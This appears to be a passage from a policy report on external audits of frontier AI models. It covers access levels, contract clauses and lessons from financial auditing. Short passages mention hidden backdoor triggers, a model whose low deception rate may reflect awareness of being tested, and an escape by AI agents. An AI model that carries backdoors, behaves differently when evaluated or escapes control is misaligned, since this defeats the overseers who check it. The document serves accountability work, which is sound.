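The information may concern the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own tests, or the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe three degrees of disclosure for each. For the developer's own tests, the lowest degree is a set of assertions, such as a yes-or-no statement on whether internal results conflict with the assessor's. The next degree adds the methods and sample sizes, and the highest provides the full reports and transcripts. The assertions are only written representations, and the assessor would need the full reports to check them.

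The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, assessors who have one to three weeks can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or re-run failed ones. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one the assessor tested.

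Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2: everything in AL1, plus | AL3: everything in AL2, plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries and answers; chain of thought; versions from different points in training; a version without training to refuse; the ability to switch safety filters off | Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the assessor specifies; direct access to the filters |
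| Information | System prompt and tools; broad topics in the training data; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | How the developer ran its tests; non-public settings and tool configurations | Full test reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
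| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Gradients show how a model's output would change if its internal numbers changed slightly. An assessor can use them to search efficiently for an input that causes bad behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues think these levels match the Code's three standards for appropriate access: best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. On that reading, AL1 is the minimum for developers that signed the Code. They also think developers could clearly offer AL2 today. However, they worked from public information and accept that others may read the Code differently.

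AL1 requires more than its description, "minimal information", suggests. It includes a good deal of detail about the safeguards and access to a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

The labels also don't have a standard meaning. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL1. Hurel and colleagues adopted the labels four months later but put both items in AL2. A developer that promised "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the model's reasoning and cite Hurel and colleagues to justify it. The contract should list every item and use the level, if at all, only as a summary.

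### Whether seeing the outputs is enough

Much of the case for deeper access goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that an assessor who can only send prompts can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that the results depend on which ones the assessor thinks of. An assessor who tries to explain a model's behaviour from inputs and outputs alone may also get the cause wrong.

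A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, illustrates the first point. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, and an assessor testing a million a second would need almost 200,000 years to try them all. An assessor who can examine the model's internals has other ways to search, although none is certain to succeed.

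Later research partly supports the argument. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, in which attacks on the models' internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. But in the AuditBench tests, the investigating agent did best with black-box tools, and Goyal and colleagues found that more queries sometimes helped more than deeper access.

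According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside assessor had piloted white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. Nobody can say how much these methods would add to assessments of the most advanced commercial systems. Only developers can allow the experiments that would show this, and they can call the benefit unproven partly because they haven't done so.

The 2024 paper's title is probably right about claims that a model lacks a backdoor or a hidden objective. It is too broad for claims about a benchmark score, which an assessor can check through an ordinary interface, or about a committee's approval, which an assessor cannot confirm by examining the weights.

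### What assessors have received

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had at most a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. That is about a quarter of the Code's 20 business days, so the short testing period alone would have kept the engagement from meeting AL1. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help an assessor distinguish this effect from genuinely good behaviour, but a week would have left little time to read them.

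Government institutes have received more access when they were testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters. They also provided details of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses, content policies and the filters' scores. This is close to what AL2 requires for safeguards, and the developers probably agreed to it because they wanted to find holes before attackers did.

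Such work covers only some governance claims. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, all in areas that matter for security. In 2025, the US government refocused CAISI on national security, which includes searching for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. Neither role amounts to checking whether a developer followed its own release policy.

Developers have also, at various times, granted grey-box access such as fine-tuning on an assessor's own data, control over sampling, and log-probabilities. But Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, or more detail about training data than AL1 requires. At least once, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation is useful, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

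Engagements in 2026 don't show a steady move towards deeper access. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the Code's figure. The researchers who investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents could not query the main model, and the assessors who tested a Google model inside an enclave could not see its weights. But these are only a few cases, and developers and assessors chose what to disclose about them.

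AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, specifies "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues. These include enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. The standard recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. The forum also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users can.

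The last recommendation is sensible, since an assessor who cannot do what customers can do will miss risks that customers create. The general condition is harder to apply because how much access is "enough" depends on the claim. An assessor who cites AEF-1 in a negotiation still has to explain why checking the claim requires, for example, the logs of failed test runs.

### The developers' case for limits

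The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, gives the fullest statement of the developers' position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but says they complement internal work rather than replace it. It says access should fit the purpose of the assessment, and developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and model weights.

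The report distinguishes three purposes. Confirmation checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, a robustness assessment applies the assessor's own methods, and supplementation adds expertise the developer lacks.

The access an assessor needs depends on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor checking whether safeguards stop an attacker should test the model with its safeguards on, while one checking what the model could do if they failed needs a version with few or no safeguards. Repeating the developer's tests requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Reviewing the design of those tests requires mainly documents, and is most useful while the developer can still change the tests.

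Granting access also creates work and risks for developers. Repeating a large set of tests takes a lot of computing power, and staff have to supervise visitors while preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues add that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, that a dishonest assessor could use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack, and that people who assess several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. That was a fair point in 2025, but assessors can hardly gain experience without access.

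A "minimum necessary" standard is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what is necessary. For a narrow claim, the assessor can list the records in advance, and the developer loses little by limiting access to them. But an assessor looking for unknown problems can't say beforehand which file will matter. If the developer alone decides, it can exclude the evidence most likely to embarrass it while sincerely believing that evidence to be irrelevant.

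The forum also has a rather loose idea of an outsider. It says that open-ended assessment can involve internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. These assessors may do excellent work, but they are employees, so presenting their findings under the heading "third-party assessment" would mislead readers.

Charnock and colleagues think the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already pay for outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because a company may buy a limited assessment for its reputation and still lose by granting a deeper one. Their other argument, that safeguards used in other industries can reduce most of the risks, is more persuasive.

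### Which kinds of access are dangerous

Hurel and colleagues rated eight kinds of access against the harms each might enable. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes a little or indirectly. The table shows part of their matrix, and a dash means they gave no rating.

| Kind of access | Stealing the model | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
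|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

Every kind of access carries some risk. Even with queries alone, a rival could collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them. Test results that list a model's known weaknesses would save an attacker a lot of work. The ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall.

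However, a developer shouldn't treat the ratings as a reason to refuse access. Once a product is on sale, every customer can send queries, so withholding that access from an assessor protects almost nothing. The matrix covers only the risks of access, and a developer or regulator still has to compare them with the risk of releasing a model that nobody outside has examined properly.

The evidence behind the ratings is limited as well. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples are incidents that did not involve third-party evaluators. Perhaps the closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That leak is a strong argument against handing out copies, but much weaker evidence about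 the risk of letting an assessor examine activations through an interface on the developer's own servers.

### Safeguards for deeper access

The most useful safeguard is probably a restricted interface. The assessor sends an instruction, such as "strengthen this concept at layer 20 and return the answer", and the developer's servers carry it out. The weights stay on those servers, and the interface can block bulk downloads. The assessor has to trust that the results came from the right model, though a secure enclave can help confirm this.

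On-site rooms suit documents better than experiments. An assessor can read test reports and board minutes there without taking copies, while the developer screens and escorts visitors. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries do this routinely. The assessor should get permission to take notes and come back, because they may notice a contradiction between two documents only after the first visit.

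A clean team is a small group that sees a developer's secrets and passes on only its conclusions. Its members agree not to work for a competitor on related matters for a time. This addresses the concern that know-how will pass between companies, but qualified assessors are so few that a long exclusion could leave nobody to examine the next developer. The non-compete clauses that Hurel and colleagues suggest need a short time limit for the same reason.

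Developers can also require assessors to use monitored devices, and can log what the assessors open. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing these logs to detect theft. But the logs also contain the assessor's test prompts and show which records the assessor found suspicious. One solution is to give the logs to a security team that may open them only after a suspected breach and may not share them with the people who built the model.

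Other precautions place very little burden on the assessor, such as accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, and permissions limited to the systems named in the contract. Hurel and colleagues also want developers to check an assessor's security before granting access. A university group may struggle to pass such a check, but the developer could lend it secure equipment instead of excluding it.

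### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (some reports list SpaceX's AI business, xAI) promised to hire outside auditors under an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the accord has four points, including internal controls, outside assessment and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

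Stan sets out the dates that the companies agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit.

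A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. The auditor would then agree to a scope and a fee without knowing the criteria, and the company could write standards that it already meets. An auditor in this position should sign a contract for a short first stage and agree to the main work once the standards exist.

Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Another auditor makes a similar argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both authors work in the industry that would benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave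 these questions open.

The assessment requirements also seem to leave auditors' access unspecified. Duball describes the requirements as broad, and neither Duball nor Desai reports any rule on which models, records or staff an auditor may see. Auditors should assume they will get only what they negotiate. They have some leverage this month because six companies each need to hire an auditor by the same date.

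A separate voluntary framework covers government testing. Companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). That is about 21 business days, so the longest period under this framework is roughly the ordinary minimum under the EU's Code.

### Testing without permission

An assessor who can't reach an agreement can still test the public product, as academic researchers do. One advantage is that the developer may not know which account is the assessor's. Even an assessor with a contract should consider buying an ordinary subscription, to compare the model customers use with the one the developer supplied for testing.

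But the method comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. The public product also has its safeguards on, and Charnock and colleagues point out that query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

Assessors also face personal risks. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon behaves much like someone who wants to make one, so the developer may close the account or claim that the tester broke its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers commit to protecting good-faith safety research from account suspensions and legal action. A promise not to sue would, on its own, be of little help to a researcher whose account is suspended halfway through a study.

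A developer's safe harbour binds only that developer. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a third party from suing if the tester exposes their data. The developer also has to decide who counts as acting in good faith, so the promise should specify the conditions, such as reporting dangerous findings privately first and not collecting other users' data.

Some developers vet people in advance instead. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives approved security researchers models with fewer restrictions. Hurel and colleagues note that it covers only cybersecurity. It also lets the developer decide who may test. That is reasonable for a model that can write attack code, but it gives up part of the independence that makes public testing worthwhile.

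### Clauses to secure before starting

Developers' standard terms will mainly protect the developer, and some can damage an assessment. For example, Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts require assessors to destroy data after the assessment. That reduces the risk of leaks, but an assessor who has destroyed every transcript can't defend a finding that the developer later disputes. The following clauses protect the assessment.

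| Clause | What it should say | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and criteria | The exact claim, the version of the policy and the rule for reaching a verdict | The developer changing the standard after seeing the results |
| List of access | Every model version, tool, record and interview, by name | Arguments over what "appropriate" or "AL2" means |
| Identity of the model | A hash or other identifier for the tested version, and notice of later changes | A report on one model helping to sell another |
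| Time | A number of business days that starts when access works, with extra days for faults | Technical delays using up the testing period |
| Practical support | High enough query limits, and a named employee who must answer questions | Access that exists on paper but is too slow to use |
| Privacy of tests | No training on the assessor's prompts, and no reading of them except after a suspected security breach | The developer preparing the model for the test |
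| Unexpected findings | The right to ask for more evidence, and a written reason for each refusal | A narrow list of questions hiding a problem found along the way |
| Publication | The assessor publishes the conclusions, scope and limits; the developer may remove only defined secrets, by a fixed date | The developer delaying or softening bad news |
| Keeping evidence | A secure copy for a fixed period, if necessary with a neutral third party | The loss of the evidence behind a disputed finding |
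| Serious danger | A deadline for telling the developer, and an authority the assessor may tell if it does not act | Confidentiality concealing an urgent risk |
| Safe harbour | No lawsuits or account bans for good-faith testing within the scope | Legal threats that discourage thorough testing |
| Early ending | Payment for work done, and the right to say that the assessment stopped and why | The developer quietly ending an assessment that is going badly |
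| Use of the report | No quotation without the scope and main limits | A narrow finding becoming "independently tested" in an advertisement |

The clause on serious danger needs a lawyer's review, because the right authority to contact differs between countries and the assessor may have legal duties of its own.

Few developers will accept the whole list, and an assessor may reasonably concede some of it. Only seven days of testing or a missing log will weaken an assessment, but readers can allow for that if they know about it. The right to publish the scope and limits is therefore the clause to insist on, and an assessor who can't get it should consider turning down the work.

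## What financial auditors do about evidence and access

Financial auditors have long dealt with the problems that AI assessors now face. The company they audit pays them, holds most of the evidence and wants a favorable report. In response, the profession has written rules on which evidence to trust and what to report when evidence is missing, and many countries give auditors a legal right to see a company's records.

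Two bodies wrote most of the relevant auditing rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the US and inspects the firms that audit them.

### Breaking accounts into assertions

A set of accounts contains thousands of claims, so auditors sort them into types called assertions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lists five types. The table shows each one with its nearest equivalent for a developer's claim that "we tested this model before release and found no serious problems".

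| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In the developer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The assets exist and the recorded sales happened | The test runs took place |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing, including debts | The developer has reported every run, including the bad ones |
| Valuation | The amounts are right | The scores are correct and measure what the developer says they measure |
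| Rights and obligations | The company owns the assets and owes the debts | No close equivalent; perhaps that the results belong to the version on sale |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts describe each item properly | The summary describes the results fairly |

Zhao borrows the distinction between occurrence and completeness for claims about AI agents. The rest of the comparison is looser.

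The errors an auditor can find depend on which records the auditor starts from. Tracing sales from the company's ledger back to delivery notes can catch invented sales, but to find omitted ones, the auditor has to start from the delivery notes. With assets, auditors usually worry more about whether the recorded items exist than whether any are missing, because companies are more tempted to overstate what they own. An AI developer is more tempted to leave out a bad test result, so an assessor should worry more about missing results. The assessor could start with the job records from the developer's computing cluster and check which test runs are missing from the report.

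For each important assertion, auditors need evidence that is "sufficient" (there is enough of it) and "appropriate" (it is relevant and reliable). A riskier assertion needs more evidence, but AS 1105 says that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, statements from a hundred employees that they never saw a model give a dangerous answer are a poor substitute for one good test.

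### Which evidence auditors trust more

AS 1105 ranks evidence by where it comes from and how the auditor got it. In general:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
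- The company's own information is more reliable when it has effective controls over that information.

The international standard, ISA 500, has nearly the same ranking and adds that documents are more reliable than spoken statements. The IAASB is revising the standard, and its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records. The IAASB (2026) is accepting comments until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version.

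Statements from the company's staff come low in the ranking. Under AS 1105, asking staff questions is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about an important assertion or about whether a control works. ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, requires the auditor to obtain signed statements from managers, but these are not sufficient evidence on their own either. If managers refuse to confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

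When an auditor relies on one of the company's own specialists, such as a property valuer, AS 1105 also requires the auditor to evaluate the specialist's data, assumptions and methods. The more the company can influence the specialist, the more persuasive the evidence has to be. An AI assessor could apply the same rule to a developer's internal safety testers, who may be the best in the field but still report to the developer.

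A recent addition to AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company receives from an outside source and passes to the auditor, such as a downloaded bank statement. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over how the company received and stored it. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). An AI assessor should make the same checks on a cloud provider's invoice that the developer forwards.

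### Wirecard

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 shows why the ranking matters. Wirecard reported €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, that trustees supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years.

The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. This evidence was second-hand, because it did not come from the bank, which knew the balance. The trustee's documents may still have looked like independent evidence because the trustee was outside the company.

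By the 2019 audit, the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing its balances were false. Within days Wirecard said the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency.

A direct request to OCBC would probably have exposed the problem years earlier, if EY had found the bank's contact details itself rather than taking them from Wirecard or the trustee. EY said that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even robust audit procedures may not uncover collusion. Under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents, so this is a reasonable defence for missing a good forgery. It is a much weaker defence for not asking the bank, because direct confirmation is useful precisely when the auditor can't recognise a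 forgery. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

### Materiality and levels of assurance

Auditors look for material errors rather than every error. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. A common rule of thumb for a profitable company sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, or £5 million on a profit of £100 million. Three errors of £2 million would each fall below that threshold, but together they could be material if they all inflate profit.

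PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which covers reports other than a clean opinion, says that materiality depends on qualitative judgements as well as size. For example, a £50,000 payment may matter a great deal if it was a bribe.

Zhao leaves materiality out, so a single unapproved email contradicts the claim that a person approves every email. A professional auditor would more likely ask whether the claim was true "in all material respects". An unapproved email with a public brochure attached might not be material, while one with a client's medical file would be. Allowing for materiality makes the verdict more useful to a buyer, but it also gives the operator an excuse for exceptions. An assessor who allows for it should define it before reading the records, based on the harm an exception could do.

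Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance, both set out in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. To give reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states an opinion, such as "the statement is correct in all material respects". An ordinary audit of accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute.

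For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work than for reasonable assurance and reports that nothing came to their attention suggesting that the statement is materially wrong. Readers can easily mistake this for confirmation that the statement is correct, but its value depends on how thoroughly the practitioner checked.

Brundage and colleagues call the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels limited assurance, and most of today's outside assessments of AI would reach that level at best. At this level the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. Their sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through an API "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They very roughly estimate that an audit at this level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level, where the auditor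 relies mainly on direct evidence gathered over several months, might cost $1 million or more. They acknowledge that the lowest level would not count as an audit in some other fields, so it would be safer to call it something else.

### What the law lets auditors see

Section 499 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor a right of access "at all times" to its books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also require directors, employees and UK subsidiaries to provide any information and explanations the auditor thinks necessary for the audit. Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor materially misleading information commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Failing to answer without delay is a lesser offence. An auditor who doesn't get all the necessary information must say so in the audit report.

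The Act also requires each director to confirm that, as far as they know, the auditor has all the relevant information. To discourage directors from protecting themselves by not asking questions, it makes them confirm that they have taken the steps they should have taken to check this. A similar duty on an AI company's directors would give more weight to their statements about safety tests.

These rights don't let an auditor require information from the company's customers or bank. For an overseas subsidiary, the auditor can only require the parent company to take reasonable steps to get the information. The rights also exist for the audit of the accounts, so a financial auditor can't use them to investigate a claim about model safety that has no bearing on the company's finances.

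US law goes further in one respect, by penalising companies when a regulator can't inspect their auditors. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, the US markets regulator must ban trading in a company's securities if a foreign government's position prevents the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for two years in a row (originally three). In 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put many US-listed Chinese companies at risk of a trading ban. China allowed full inspections in 2022, before any of those companies reached the deadline.

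The law works like the version of the void rule in which missing evidence means no permission, but it does not assume that an uninspected audit is wrong. It succeeded because the companies at risk, and a government that cared about them, had a strong reason to want the inspections. A private AI assessor has no comparable leverage unless a regulator or a large customer makes access a condition of doing business.

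### When evidence is missing

Auditors call an inability to obtain necessary evidence a scope limitation. A table in IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* shows that they treat it differently from evidence that the accounts are wrong. In the table, "pervasive" roughly means that the problem affects much of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

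| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor says the accounts are fair "except for" a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor says they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

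If management causes the limitation after the auditor has accepted the job, ISA 705 sets out what to do:

1. The auditor asks management to remove the limitation.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board or its equivalent, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If the other evidence is good enough, there is no scope limitation and the auditor carries on.
4. If it isn't, and the possible errors would be material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion.
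5. If they could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

AS 3105 is slightly stricter about motives. The auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client itself significantly restricts the audit.

Brundage and colleagues cite both standards to support a tougher rule. They write that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that this is consistent with established practice. If drawing an adverse inference means concluding that the company's claim is false, the standards don't support it. ISA 705 allows an adverse opinion only when the auditor has sufficient evidence that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong. Under AS 3105, adverse opinions and disclaimers are also separate, and auditors should not issue a disclaimer when they believe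 that the accounts contain material errors.

The standards do support a weaker reading. A refusal can hurt the company, since investors and lenders usually treat a disclaimer as very bad news. It can also make the auditor more suspicious. Under ISA 505, which covers outside confirmations, an auditor whose client won't let them write to a bank must ask why and reconsider the risk of fraud. The refusal affects how hard the auditor looks, but the missing document doesn't count as proof. Courts would be a better precedent for Brundage and colleagues, since they can sometimes infer that a document would have harmed the party that destroyed or withheld it.

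A finding that evidence is missing can be a serious warning. After a special investigation of Wirecard, KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not determine whether certain revenues existed. Wirecard collapsed two months later. KPMG was right not to go beyond its evidence, but its report should not have reassured anyone.

Under AS 3105, an auditor who disclaims an opinion should not list the procedures they carried out, because the list may overshadow the disclaimer. For the same reason, an auditor who rejects the accounts as a whole, or disclaims an opinion on them, can't also praise individual items. AI assessors would do well to copy the second rule. If an assessor could not reach a conclusion on whether a model was safe to deploy but added that the cyber tests were excellent, the developer could quote only the praise. An assessor hired to check only the cyber tests can report on them,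 as long as the report makes that scope clear.

The first rule suits AI assessments less well. Readers of a financial auditor's disclaimer know roughly what an audit involves, but AI assessments vary so much that readers need to be told what the assessor did. The assessor could put the disclaimer first and list the procedures in an appendix.

AS 3105 also distinguishes evidence the auditor couldn't get from evidence that can't exist yet. Nobody can prove in advance how a lawsuit will end, so an auditor can give a clean opinion if the available evidence supports management's estimate. But if the evidence exists, or once did, and management withheld or discarded it, that is a scope limitation. An AI assessor can treat predictions about a model's future behaviour in much the same way, by judging whether the developer's forecast is reasonable on the evidence available now, but it would be a scope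 limitation if the developer had deleted test logs.

### How often audits lack support

The PCAOB checks a selection of audits every year. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that the most serious category, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the firm issued its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the deficiency rates for the six largest firms.

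| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. For 2024, the PCAOB expected a deficiency rate of 61% for firms outside the big international networks that it inspects only every three years, compared with 39% across all the firms it inspected. The overall rate was 46% in 2023. The PCAOB saw further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026). Audits of brokerage firms, which it inspects separately, had a fault rate of 66% that year (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

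These rates don't show how often audits in general lack support, because the PCAOB mostly picks audits it considers risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed in 2025, it chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random. None of the 24 Deloitte audits it picked at random in 2024 and 2025 had a Part I.A deficiency. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Inspectors also read only part of each audit.

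A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its books. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counts 312 inspected audits at the six firms in 2025. About 40 of them (13%) were deficient, but only one restatement of accounts came to light. A deficient audit is therefore more like an "undecidable" verdict than a "contradicted" one.

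The sharp improvement in 2025 may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that a drop as large as EY's would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, since the Trump administration has replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but calls this speculation about a confidential process.

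The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspections became less strict, or the mix of audits changed. The PCAOB also warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. The trend outside the US is less encouraging. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey to which regulators from 52 jurisdictions contributed.

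Even if the improvement is real, the figures should make people cautious about early AI audits. Financial auditors have detailed standards, legal rights to information and a regulator that reads their files, yet inspectors still often find that they lacked the evidence for their opinions. New AI audit firms have few of these advantages, and nobody would publish their failure rates. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want an AI counterpart to the PCAOB.

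### What carries over to AI

Outside confirmation is probably the easiest auditing method to borrow. If a developer produces a letter from an outside evaluator clearing its model, the assessor should contact the evaluator directly, using contact details found independently, and ask which version it tested and what it was not allowed to see. However, this method can't confirm much of what happens inside a developer, because nobody outside sees it.

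AI also has nothing like double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction is recorded twice. A company that invents €10 million of revenue also has to invent something it received in return, such as cash or a customer's debt. Wirecard's invented profits needed a matching entry elsewhere in its accounts, and somebody could check a bank balance. A developer that drops a failed test from its report doesn't need to invent anything to balance it. Compute accounts come closest, because the chip-hours must have been used for something, but a short test uses too few to stand out.

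Financial auditors also have settled criteria, because they compare accounts with detailed accounting standards that the company didn't write. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and a developer's own safety policy may not be neutral or complete. An assessor can still check whether the developer followed that policy, but should not present the result as an opinion that the model is safe. ISAE 3000 also requires practitioners to refuse a job if its terms restrict them so much that they expect to disclaim a conclusion, unless the law requires them to take it. The firms now negotiating with the six companies that signed the White House accord could use that rule to argue for better access.

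Finally, a company's accounts cover a period that has ended, but an AI system may change the week after an assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. This is mainly a problem for claims about how a system behaves now. If an assessor establishes that a developer finished its tests on 14 June and released the model on 20 June, a later update may make that finding less relevant but can't make it wrong. Financial audit methods are likely to work best for claims about what a company did and when.

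## What product safety certifiers do about evidence and access

Product certifiers examine the product itself and inspect the factory that makes it. They keep going back because a factory can switch to a cheaper power cord the month after its kettle passes a safety test. Financial auditors, by contrast, mostly review a year that has ended. The mark of UL, a US testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

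### How a kettle gets its mark

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, requires independent certification for much of the equipment used at work. It leaves the job to private organisations called nationally recognised testing laboratories. The steps below come from the regulation, in eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, and from the detailed rules in OSHA's *NRTL Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2019). For an office kettle, they work roughly like this:

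1. The laboratory identifies the written safety standard for that type of appliance. It can't make one up for the occasion. A standard normally qualifies only if industry, users, consumers and officials could comment on it, and OSHA has to evaluate any alternative.
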